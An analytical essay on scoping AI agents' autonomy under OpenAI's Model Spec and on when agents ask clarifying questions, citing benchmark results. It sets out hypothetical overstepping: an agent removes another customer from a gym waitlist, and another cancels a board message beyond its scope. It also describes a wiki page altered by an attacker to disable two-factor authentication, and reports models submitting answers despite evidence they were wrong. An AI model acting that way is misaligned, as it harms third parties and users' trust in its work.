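Its list of side effects includes purchases, emails, deleted files and web requests that contain sensitive data. In one example, a user gives her income and Social Security number and asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit. The assistant finds a page that recommends putting both numbers into a web address for instant verification. Opening that address would look like reading another page, but it would send both numbers to an unknown site. Even with read-only access to the company's files, the revenue assistant could make the same mistake by searching the web for the company's name together with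 "Q2 revenue $11.4 million", which would disclose an unpublished result to whoever runs the search engine.

OpenAI prefers steps the assistant can undo by itself to steps it needs the user's help to undo. Before an irreversible step, the assistant should prepare in case the plan fails or someone shuts it down partway. It can back up the current state, do a dry run, record what it has done and how to undo it, and keep its work easy for an authorized person to follow.

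These precautions guard against different mistakes. A backup lets someone restore the report template if the assistant damages it, but a dry run is more useful for the email. The assistant could prepare the message and recipient list without sending anything, and might find that the list still includes someone who left in June.

The assistant needs more judgment to follow the side-effects guidance than the scope rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance as a decision rubric, with considerations that the model has to balance against others, such as finishing quickly. If the right balance is unclear, the assistant should settle it in the agreed scope if practical, and otherwise make an assumption that would be acceptable under any plausible reading of the user's wishes.

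OpenAI changed the authority level of this guidance when it revised the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. In the 2025 edition, the sections on scope and side effects were both at root level, so no user or developer could override them. The revision moves the guidance on controlling side effects to user level, where users can override it with an explicit instruction. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new text also gives clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals.

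In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer thezvi regrets the move but relays an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it changes little in practice because users could already permit so much. That is plausible for losses that fall on the user. If the manager says she doesn't need a backup of her own draft, the assistant has little reason to insist. Her waiver should count for much less when someone else would bear the loss. A related rule, which stays at root level, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An assistant that sends the email because it suspects the department heads are fictional will do serious damage if they are real.

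### A scope for the revenue report

For the quarterly report, the manager and the assistant might agree on the following before it opens the database.

| Part of the scope | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Goal | Draft the Q2 revenue report in the company template, covering 1 May to 31 July |
| Permitted sub-goals | Total the sales by product and region, draw charts, write up to two pages of commentary, and look for last year's figures in the finance archive |
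| Allowed tools | Sales database and finance archive (read only), spreadsheet and document editors, messages to the manager |
| Constraints on tools | Save new files in the report folder only, work on a copy of the template, and put no company figures in web requests |
| Maximum cost | $20 of computing for the whole job, including sub-agents, and no purchases |
| Latest time | 5 p.m. today |
| Trade-offs | If time runs short, finish and check the tables before writing commentary |
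| Pause and ask | If the database and the ledger differ by more than 1 percent, if the job needs data from outside the two sources, or before anyone except the manager receives the report |
| Sub-agents | No more than two, for charts only, with the same limits and deadline, and stopping when the manager says so |
| On finishing or running out of time | Save the draft, list the files created and any gaps, and send the list to the manager |

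The first line prevents the error that ruined the bad run. The manager can check the dates in a few seconds, and the assistant can then write its first query without guessing. For the growth line, the scope allows the assistant to search the archive for last year's sales. If it finds none, it lists the gap in its final message. Because email isn't on the list of tools, the assistant can't send the report to the department heads by mistake.

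In OpenAI's sample record, the tools, the constraints on them, the cost and the deadline each have their own field. The goal, the sub-goals, the trade-offs and most of the pause conditions would go into the free-text field. The platform can stop the assistant at 5 p.m., but it can't easily check whether a paragraph of commentary serves the report.

Suppose the manager made the scope much narrower and required her approval for every query and every saved file. The bad run had about thirty actions, so if she took an average of ten minutes to answer each request, the approvals would take about five hours. If she were in a meeting until noon, she would approve the last action at about 5 p.m., even if the work itself took no time. OpenAI warns that constant confirmations can also get users into the habit of approving everything. By the time the assistant asked whether to email the department heads,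 the question would look like the ones before it. A narrow scope can also make the report worse. If the archive were off limits, the assistant would leave the growth line blank even if last year's ledger were in the archive.

A very broad scope might read "do whatever it takes to get the Q2 report finished and out to the people who need it". The assistant could then argue that it was allowed to buy a market-data subscription to improve the commentary, ask for access to the payroll system, and send the report to everyone who received the last one. The rule against acting outside the scope would still apply but would forbid almost nothing. Even a strict rule protects the manager only to the extent that the scope describes what she meant to allow.

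### Changing the limits during the work

Sometimes the agreed limits turn out to be too narrow. The assistant may discover partway through a task that last year's ledger is in a system it has no permission to open. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant should tell the user and ask for approval whenever it can't finish within the agreed scope or a broader scope would substantially improve the result. Only the original user or developer can grant that approval.

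Text that the assistant finds along the way therefore can't normally widen its permissions. Suppose the report template contains an old note that reads "email to all department heads when complete". The manager didn't write it for today's job and may not know it is there. The question is harder when the user has told the assistant to follow a document. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include switching off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should ask for confirmation before changing anything, because the user is unlikely to have meant this. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that tool output can sometimes carry implicit authority, if following it fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The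 assistant could therefore follow a note in the template asking for figures in thousands of dollars, but not the one about emailing department heads.

The manager may also contradict herself. Thezvi discusses a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the model should check. If the user asks for one "even though I told you not to", the model should order it, because a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person. Similarly, if the manager writes "nobody else sees this" about the report at nine and "send it to the sales team" at four, the assistant should remind her of the earlier limit and send the report if she confirms. Thezvi would let users set firmer limits that take real effort to lift, which could help someone who knows she makes hasty decisions late in the day. If the limit belongs to somebody else,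 such as the finance director, the manager can't lift it even if she confirms.

### Exclusions that nobody writes down

No scope lists everything the assistant mustn't do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to get her into a gym class at 6 p.m. and gives it access to the booking site. The class is full, and she is second on the waiting list. The assistant finds that the site lets it remove the customer ahead of her, and does so. A place then comes free, and she gets it.

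The assistant has achieved the goal before the deadline, using only the tool the user allowed and spending nothing. Least privilege wouldn't have helped much, because the assistant needed the booking site to do the job properly. But the other customer has lost a place in the queue, which the user had no right to take. She could delegate only what she was entitled to do herself, and a fault in the gym's software didn't entitle her to the place. That would be true even if she had written "do whatever it takes".

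The 2025 *Model Spec* supports this conclusion in two places. OpenAI asks the assistant to consider what third parties would likely want when it interprets an instruction, and to choose methods that disrupt non-users as little as possible. An assistant following that guidance would leave the waiting list alone and tell the user she is second on it. It could also ask whether another class would do.

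The same exclusion applies in an office. Suppose the sales database runs large queries one at a time, and another analyst's query is ahead of the assistant's. If the assistant can cancel that query, doing so might get the revenue report ready an hour earlier. The manager never thought to forbid this. The assistant should still read her scope as excluding anything that takes or damages what belongs to other people, any use of passwords it happens to come across, and any attempt to get round a limit by having a sub-agent do the forbidden step. According to thezvi, the revised *Model Spec* includes a note against circumventing restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

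An assistant may also have unwritten reasons to pause. In an example from the 2026 revision, a user asks the model to find somewhere nearby and order chicken pad thai if it costs less than $20. The model can see an old order in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants it to ask whether to add a note about the allergy before placing the order, even if the price is under the limit. Ignoring the allergy and adding the note without asking both count as mistakes. Thezvi finds the example odd, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it. Thezvi also complains in the same article that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach little about difficult cases. The gym booking has some of this weakness too, since few people would defend removing the other customer.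 It would be harder to decide whether the assistant could phone the gym every five minutes to ask about cancellations.

### A fixed rule or good judgment

The strictest rule in the 2025 scope section is that "No exceptions apply", even when an action outside the scope seems to be in the user's best interest. Suppose the revenue assistant notices at 2:50 p.m. that a message the manager has scheduled to go to the board at 3 p.m. contains wrong figures. It could cancel the message, but its scope covers only the report. It can warn her, but if she doesn't answer, it has to let the message go out.

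Suppose cancelling is worth +10 to her if the assistant is right and −100 if it is wrong, perhaps because the board needed the figures for a vote and the assistant had misread them. If the assistant is right 95 percent of the time, cancelling is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, and she loses that much by keeping the rule. If it is right only 85 percent of the time, cancelling is worth −6.5. The break-even point is about 91 percent. An assistant that is right 85 percent of the time but estimates its accuracy at 95 percent would cancel the message and expect this to help her. The manager can't tell which kind of assistant she has, so she has good reason to prefer the rule until she has some evidence about its judgment.

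OpenAI gives further arguments for explicit rules. An assistant sees only part of the user's situation and may not know what safeguards exist elsewhere, so even a more intelligent one could misjudge the case. For example, the manager's deputy might already be correcting the figures. Rules also make behavior easier to predict and give the public something definite to criticize. Where people disagree about how to balance competing values, intelligence alone doesn't determine the answer. According to a passage of the 2026 revision that thezvi quotes, the model may help the user reflect, but it should not act on its prediction of her eventual decision as if she had already made it.

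The case for letting an assistant use its judgment is that people write scopes before they know what will happen. Anthropic guides its Claude models with a written constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* presents OpenAI's new emphasis on values as an echo of Anthropic's approach. Thezvi sees the two companies moving further apart, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action while Claude's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. Relying on character is most clearly attractive in the gym case, where an assistant that cared about strangers wouldn't need a rule about waiting lists. Thezvi also criticizes OpenAI for retiring the *Model Spec*'s section on loving humanity as though it were a matter of style. But an assistant that cares about people may also be more inclined to cancel the message to the board, and it could mean well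 without knowing what the deputy is doing.

In practice, OpenAI's approach also depends on the assistant's judgment to weigh side effects and work out what the user has implicitly agreed to. OpenAI acknowledges that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters about a model's behavior, and it counts respecting scopes of autonomy among the skills and dispositions that more autonomous systems will need. Judgment is most useful for finding exclusions the user didn't think to write down, because an assistant that gets one wrong usually does too little and can still ask. Using judgment to justify exceeding the limits is riskier, since the resulting mistake may be impossible to undo. The manager can reduce the drawbacks of a strict rule by adding a line to the scope that names a colleague the assistant may contact when she can't be reached.

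## Deciding whether to ask the user

If the manager takes the time to agree on a scope, its first line can settle the dates of the quarter. Many users won't take that time, and even a careful scope leaves something out. The assistant then has to decide, for each gap, whether to ask the user.

An assistant can use four steps to decide whether to ask the user a question. First, it has to notice that the request leaves something open. Second, it tries to find the answer in the files at hand. Third, if some doubt remains, it estimates how likely its best guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Fourth, it asks if the expected harm is greater than the burden of asking.

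### What an answer is worth

The last step comes from value-of-information theory. Let $\theta$ stand for what the manager wants, $a$ for what the assistant does, and $U(a,\theta)$ for how good the result is for her. A correct answer is then worth

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the average result if the assistant learns $\theta$ before it acts, and the second is the average result if it acts on its best guess. The off-switch game uses the same comparison, with the value of waiting as the first term. If asking lowers the result by $k$, the assistant should ask when $V$ is greater than $k$.

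For a single gap, if the best guess is wrong with probability $q$ and a wrong guess causes a loss of $L$, then $V = qL$. Asking is worthwhile when $q > k/L$.

Suppose that using the wrong quarter loses four hours, including the time to find the mistake and redo the report, and that asking loses ten minutes, mostly because it breaks the manager's concentration. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 10/240, or about 4.2 percent. If the assistant thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she means calendar quarters, guessing "fiscal" loses 72 minutes on average, so it should ask. But if it first looks in the report folder and finds that her last six reports all used fiscal quarters, that might lower the chance to 3 percent. Guessing would then lose about 7 minutes on average, which is less than asking would.

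The threshold moves a long way with the stakes. This table gives the chance of error above which asking pays.

| Cost of a wrong guess | Question costs 2 minutes | Question costs 10 minutes | Question costs 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6.7% | 33% | Never |
| 4 hours | 0.8% | 4.2% | 25% |
| 20 hours | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5% |

Answering a question might take the user two minutes if she already has the chat window open, or an hour if she has to leave a board meeting. If the wrong total reaches the department heads and they start planning around it, the mistake might waste twenty hours.

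The four hours shouldn't all be counted equally, because an hour of the assistant's time is worth less than an hour of hers. If the assistant can redo the report alone, and she loses only the twenty minutes it takes to spot and explain the mistake, asking is worthwhile only when the guess has more than a 50 percent chance of being wrong. Cheaper and faster assistants therefore strengthen the case for guessing, as long as somebody catches the mistake.

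Asking is also less useful if the manager may not know the answer or may get it wrong. If she could answer only half the time, the threshold would double to 8.3 percent. The growth line is an extreme case, because she probably can't supply the figure. If she always answers but gets it wrong 2 percent of the time, perhaps because she misreads the question, the threshold rises to about 6.2 percent. A question is worth nothing if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer.

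The assistant has to estimate its own chance of error, and underestimating it can waste more time than overestimating it. If the assistant puts the chance at 2 percent when the truth is 20, it saves a ten-minute question but loses 48 minutes on average, a net loss of 38 minutes. If it puts the chance at 20 percent when the truth is 2, it spends ten minutes to avoid an average loss of about five, a net loss of about five minutes. An assistant that enters 1 April without noticing the other reading has in effect put the chance at zero.

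Two separate doubts of 3 percent each can together justify a question that neither would justify alone. If either mistake would ruin the report, the chance of at least one is about 5.9 percent and the expected loss is about 14 minutes. A single message covering both would take perhaps 12 minutes, so it is worth sending.

### What a missing detail costs

Pu and colleagues measured the harm directly with LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), their method of deleting details from complete requests. A language model first sorts the details into goal, constraint, input and context. Time periods count as constraints, so the meaning of "Q2" belongs there. (The paper offers "Q1 2024" as an example of such a detail, although at the manager's company that phrase would still be ambiguous.)

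The language model then gives each detail two scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how badly the task goes if the assistant uses the wrong value, and guessability measures whether it could recover the right one. The name of an output file scores 0 for guessability, because somebody has to supply it. An input file that the assistant could find by listing a folder scores 0.5. The method gives priority to details with a high value of

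$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

This is a coarse version of $qL$ that uses criticality instead of the harm and the second factor instead of the chance of error.

The language model then deletes the chosen detail or replaces it with a vague phrase. In one payroll task, the original request told the assistant to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The altered request names both files and asks for a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", but no longer mentions the calculation. A person could probably work out the missing calculation from the column heading, so a language model's opinion about what is critical isn't enough.

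Pu and colleagues ran assistants several times on each altered request. They call a gap outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and the results varied, and benign if every run succeeded. They threw out alterations that created a different but complete task, such as shortening "find all users between 18 and 34" to "find all users". In a trial on office tasks, 146 of 233 deletions were outcome-critical and only 15 were benign.

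The finished set has 285 altered requests from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether an assistant can use outside software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. Pu and colleagues count a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The pass rates below are averages over the models they tested.

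| Benchmark | Complete request | Details missing, nobody to ask | Details missing, simulated user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The simulated user is a second language model that has the original request and uses it to answer the assistant's questions. On MCP-Atlas, letting the assistant ask questions recovered a little over half of the performance lost to missing details. It recovered much less on the office tasks, but those 85 requests come from only 13 originals, so a few awkward tasks can shift the average.

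Nearly all the benefit of being able to ask the user came on requests where the missing information was critical to the outcome. On these requests in MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 14 percent without a user to ask and 70 percent with one. On the benign requests, its pass rate rose from 90 to 100 percent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 95 to 85 percent. There were only 20 benign requests, so GPT-5.2's drop amounts to two tasks.

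Which missing details matter most depends on the task. In MCP-Atlas, removing a constraint or an input left Opus 4.5 passing about 40 percent of tasks or fewer, and asking then added more than 40 points. In code repair, removing part of the goal hurt nearly every model the most. A missing input did less harm, probably because models could search the code for it. Models also differ in what they can fill in alone, and so in how much they gain from asking. On the code repairs that Pu and colleagues class as outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 passed none without a user and 71 percent with one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45 percent without asking and 48 percent with a user available.

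### How many questions are enough

On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each gained 32 points when they could ask a user questions. Sonnet asked 186 questions in 300 runs, and GPT-5.2 asked about 480. At ten minutes per question, the user would spend 31 hours answering Sonnet and about 80 answering GPT-5.2. If each of the 32 rescued tasks saves four hours, each model saves the user 128 hours, leaving a net saving of about 97 hours with Sonnet and 48 with GPT-5.2.

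Asking less often isn't necessarily better. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs, and its score rose from 69 to 91 percent. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of runs and didn't improve overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Pu and colleagues compare models by the average gain per question, which can be misleading. Gemini 3 Pro's average on office tasks is the highest of any model on any of the three benchmarks, but it asked questions in only 18 percent of those runs, and its total gain was 4.8 points, against 6.5 for GPT-5.2. A model that asks one easy question and then stops can have a high average, but whether to ask depends on what the next question would add.

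In an experiment with Sonnet 4.5, extra questions helped less as the model asked more of them. The researchers added a note to its instructions about how busy the user was. When the note described an executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, Sonnet asked 124 questions, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. With no note, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the note described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions therefore added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added only 2.3.

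Sonnet also chose sensibly which questions to drop. It asked roughly one question per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the supervisor was waiting, and roughly one every five runs when the gap was benign and the user was the executive. A one-line note about the user's time can evidently serve as at least a rough substitute for $k$, even though the model never calculates anything.

A language model that graded the questions found fault with the wording in 97 percent of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained a question, and in 63 percent of those by Opus 4.5. The most common fault was combining several questions into one. This is debatable, since a manager might well prefer one message with two questions to two interruptions. Failing to ask about the most important missing information is more clearly a mistake. Pu and colleagues say poor questions are a likely reason that models that could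 ask a user still scored lower than they did on complete requests.

### Gaps that appear during the work

In principle, an assistant can spot what is missing from LHAW's altered requests by reading them at the start. But an assistant preparing a revenue report learns that it needs to ask how to treat refunds only when it opens the database and finds separate columns for gross and net sales. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), which also comes from LHAW's developer, the data company Scale AI, tests this kind of discovery.

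The benchmark has 300 tasks. Half are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are plain-language questions that the assistant must turn into SQL database queries. Human experts planted three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task, for a total of 1,131. In 42 percent of the blockers, a necessary value is missing. For example, a question asks for "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36 percent are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", and 22 percent are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones.

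Each blocker must prevent a correct result, have exactly one resolution and be too hard to guess. The resolution must not appear in the files, and finding one resolution must not reveal another. Trinh and colleagues excluded common defaults, such as three retries, because an experienced programmer would guess them. They kept a task only if models passed it no more than 5 percent of the time without help and at least one model passed it close to 90 percent of the time when given every resolution.

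To check that the gaps emerge during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and a way to ask about them, but no access to the databases. It found 11 percent of the blockers, compared with 61 percent when it had access. The detection rate fell least for contradictions, since both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself.

The assistant asks by calling a tool named `ask_human`. A language model then compares the question with a list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns that blocker's exact resolution. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

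### Scoring the questions

A score for asking has to count both missed gaps and wasted questions. Trinh and colleagues define precision as the share of an assistant's questions that target a real blocker, and recall as the share of blockers that it resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

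The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose a task has five blockers and an assistant finds four of them by asking fifty questions. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision 8 percent. An ordinary average would give it 44 percent, but its Ask-F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} \approx 14.5\%$$

The Ask-F1 formula stops an assistant from earning a high score by asking about everything. But it gives precision and recall equal weight whatever the stakes, unlike the value-of-information rule. Suppose the revenue report has five gaps, any of which would ruin it. One assistant asks three good questions and misses two gaps, which gives it 100 percent precision, 60 percent recall and an Ask-F1 of 75 percent. Another asks twelve questions and finds all five gaps, for an Ask-F1 of about 59 percent. If each question takes ten minutes of the manager's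 time and a ruined report takes four hours, she loses 270 minutes with the first assistant and 120 with the second, so the second is the better one to employ despite its lower score.

### How the models did

The table gives the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts, first with every answer supplied and then when it had to ask. The paper doesn't give the first score for the two newest models.

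| Model | SQL, answers supplied | SQL, must ask | SQL Ask-F1 | Software, answers supplied | Software, must ask | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
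| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 39% | 51% | – | 15% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 27% | 59% | – | 32% | 48% |

In the paper's text, the best of the first four models scores 38 percent on SQL and 12 percent on software. The figures in its tables are 39.3 and 9.4 percent, which match the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page.

Opus 4.6 lost more than half of its SQL score when it had to find the gaps itself. This is partly because the SQL tasks have four gaps on average, and an assistant fails a task if it misses any one of them. An assistant with a 61 percent chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, would find all four in about 14 percent of attempts. In three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36 percent of the time, close to the 39.3 percent that Opus achieved.

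The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per SQL task and found 14 percent of the blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked between six and seven and found 59 percent, but nearly two-thirds of its questions did not address a blocker. Opus 4.6 asked four or five questions per task in both SQL and software work. About half of its SQL questions addressed a blocker, but only about a quarter of its software questions did.

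Trinh and colleagues think that models miss gaps in software requirements because they have learned so many common programming patterns. The models fill each gap with the usual practice and don't recognize that there was a choice to make. Fewer usual practices exist for a database of school ratings. Revenue could cause the same problem as software, because an assistant trained on thousands of reports that use calendar quarters may overlook the possibility that the user means fiscal ones.

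Some failures came after the model had seen the problem. In one case, GPT-5.4 had a document stating that the database had no `economic_resilience` column. When asked about "stable economic conditions", it wrote a query that used that column anyway. The researchers also reviewed failed SQL runs in which a model had pursued the wrong objective or made something up. In 8 of 20 such runs (40 percent), Opus 4.6 submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, even though it could have asked the user. The sample is small, so the percentage is uncertain, but the result suggests that noticing a gap and acting on it are separate skills.

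The paper says no model finds more than half of the blockers in software tasks, but in the newest scores GPT-5.5 found 55 percent. It also passed 32 percent of the software tasks, about twice as many as Opus 4.7, and with 150 tasks that difference is unlikely to be luck. We can't tell how much of the gain comes from better questions and how much from better programming, because there is no score for GPT-5.5 with every answer supplied. On SQL, GPT-5.5 has the highest Ask-F1 in the table but passes fewer tasks than Opus 4.6. Its questions are more precise than Opus 4.6's, but it misses more blockers.

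Small differences in these rankings mean little, because Scale Labs gives a margin of about 5 points either way for the leading models. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro share first place on its leaderboard, with combined scores from 20 to 28 percent. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-5.5.

### Helping an assistant notice

If models mostly fail because they don't notice gaps in a request, instructions to look for gaps should help. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate how much the request leaves unclear before every action. A rating of 0 means the goal settles everything, 0.5 means it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the model must ask the user. The model rates its confidence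 in the action separately, which keeps doubt about the user's wishes apart from doubt about the work.

The most useful part of that prompt may be the question of whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. It draws the model's attention to choices it would otherwise make without noticing. The threshold is cruder than the value-of-information rule because it doesn't account for harm. The wrong font for a chart title and the wrong quarter could both rate 0.5, but only the quarter is worth interrupting the user to ask about.

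In *CONTRA* (2026), a method for assistants that write code, the assistant first collects many possible questions and then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. This matches the theory, in which a question that can't change the action has no value. The paper compares CONTRA with two approaches that let the model decide whether to ask: direct prompting, which it credits partly to Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), and Edwards and Schuster's Ask-or-Assume (2026). Both often missed necessary questions. With a limit of five questions, CONTRA had the best balance of precision and recall with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. It also beat two complete programming assistants, Claude Code and OpenHands, running on the same model.

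General advice to plan or reflect seems to have less effect. Pu and colleagues tried four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on the office tasks. It asked in 80 percent of runs when it had to write an explicit plan, and in 73 percent with the simplest prompt. But on outcome-critical requests with a user available, the results for all four prompts were between 17 and 19 percent, a spread smaller than the effect of one task in the set of forty.

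### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users in these experiments know the answer and give it immediately and willingly. A real manager might reply hours later, or answer a different question from the one the assistant asked. Late replies and answers to the wrong question both lower the value of asking, as the thresholds of 8.3 and 6.2 percent showed. The gains in LHAW are therefore probably larger than the same questions would produce in an office.

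Tests of simulated users mostly check whether they recognize a good question. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, compares the decisions of a rule-based simulated user with those of a language model on 200 questions, and the two agreed on 193. This is reassuring about the scoring, but it doesn't show that either behaves like a person.

In human-labeled tests, the judge behind `ask_human` accepted 91 percent of the valid questions. At that rate, an assistant that asked one good question about each of four gaps in a task would get all four answers about 69 percent of the time. Trinh and colleagues added more phrasings to the list wherever the judge did badly, and an assistant can reword a question and try again, but the judge's errors may still explain some of the difference between the two columns of scores.

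The judge also matches each question to at most one blocker. If an assistant asks "Do you want fiscal quarters, and should I subtract refunds?", it gets an answer to only one of the two. A human would answer both in one reply. Assistants that do well on this benchmark may learn to send four short messages when a busy manager would much rather have one.

The test instructions make missing information easier to notice than it would be in ordinary use. Pu and colleagues told the assistants that the task might be missing critical information, that they should ask for it, and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The HiL-Bench instructions say that a knowledgeable human is available and that the assistant should ask about anything it can't resolve. A finance manager who types one line about a Q2 report gives no such warning. Because models missed so many gaps even with this help,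 the evidence that they ask too little is fairly strong.

The evidence about asking too much is weaker. Every task in HiL-Bench contains at least three blockers, so the benchmark has no tasks where the assistant should ask nothing. LHAW does better because 70 of its 285 altered requests have benign gaps, but even those requests have had something removed. An assistant tuned on such tests could learn to assume that every request has a hidden problem.

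Each blocker in HiL-Bench also has a single right answer. This makes scoring possible but leaves out the common case where the user hasn't settled on an answer. The manager may never have thought about refunds. If the assistant asks whether to subtract them, she might say "whatever we did last time", and the assistant would have to go back to the folder it should have searched first. Or she might start to wonder what the department heads expect, and take a day to decide. The question would then have taken far more than ten minutes, but it might also have been the most useful one the assistant asked.

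## Choosing when to ask, and proceeding on a stated assumption

The break-even rule compares asking with guessing at a single moment, but in a task of a hundred actions the assistant also has to choose when to ask. If it asks at the start, it may interrupt the user over something it would have found in the next file. If it asks near the end, it may already have built most of the work on a wrong guess. If it doesn't ask at all, it needs to make a guess that does little damage and that the user can correct.

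### How an answer loses value

Gulati and colleagues explain the effect of delay through what they call commitment. Let $d$ be the missing detail, $V_d(t)$ the value of learning it after $t$ actions, and $C_d(t)$ the share of the work that already depends on it. Then

$$V_d(t) \;\le\; V_d(0)\,\big(1 - C_d(t)\big)$$

The assistant can't take back actions it has built on a guess, so the answer can only improve what remains.

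The value of learning a missing detail should fall at different speeds for different details. Almost every step depends on the goal, so the value of learning it should fall early and steeply. The value of learning about a missing input, such as a file's location, should fall more evenly, because only the steps that use the data need it and the assistant may find the file itself. The value of learning a constraint is harder to predict. An assistant can break a rule for hours without noticing, and a late answer may then force it to redo finished work.

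The paper defines $C_d(t)$ as a share of the actions taken so far, which gives odd results. Suppose the revenue assistant opens the database and then takes nine actions that all rest on its start date. That definition makes it 90 percent committed, so the answer can be worth at most a tenth of its original value, even though 20 of the task's 30 actions remain. The formula makes more sense if $C_d(t)$ is a share of all the actions in the task, which here gives 9/30, or 30 percent.

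With that reading, if a guess has a 30 percent chance of being wrong and a wrong guess loses four hours, getting the manager's answer about quarters at the start saves 72 minutes on average. Spread evenly over thirty actions, the four-hour loss is 8 minutes per action, so each action that depends on the date and is taken before asking reduces the average saving by 2.4 minutes. After fifteen such actions, the answer saves 36 minutes on average. After twenty-six, it saves less than the ten minutes the question takes.

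This treats the harm as building up evenly, which is wrong when one step causes most of it. If sending the wrong total to the department heads would raise the loss from four hours to twenty, asking just before the email still avoids an expected loss of 30 percent of the extra sixteen hours, or nearly five hours. The assistant should certainly ask then, even though asking would save almost none of the work.

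### Supplying the answer at different points

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of timing using 84 of LHAW's altered requests, each with at least one detail removed. They first ran each task with the complete request to count the actions it took. They then ran the altered version and supplied the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of that number of actions, in a message worded as an afterthought ("By the way, please give me the result in CSV format"). The assistants could not ask for the information themselves. In two further conditions, they either received the complete request or never received the missing information.

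GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three sets of tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 worked only on MCP-Atlas. With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs. A case is one model working on one altered request, and the table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Tasks and missing detail | Cases | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete request |
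|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
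| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

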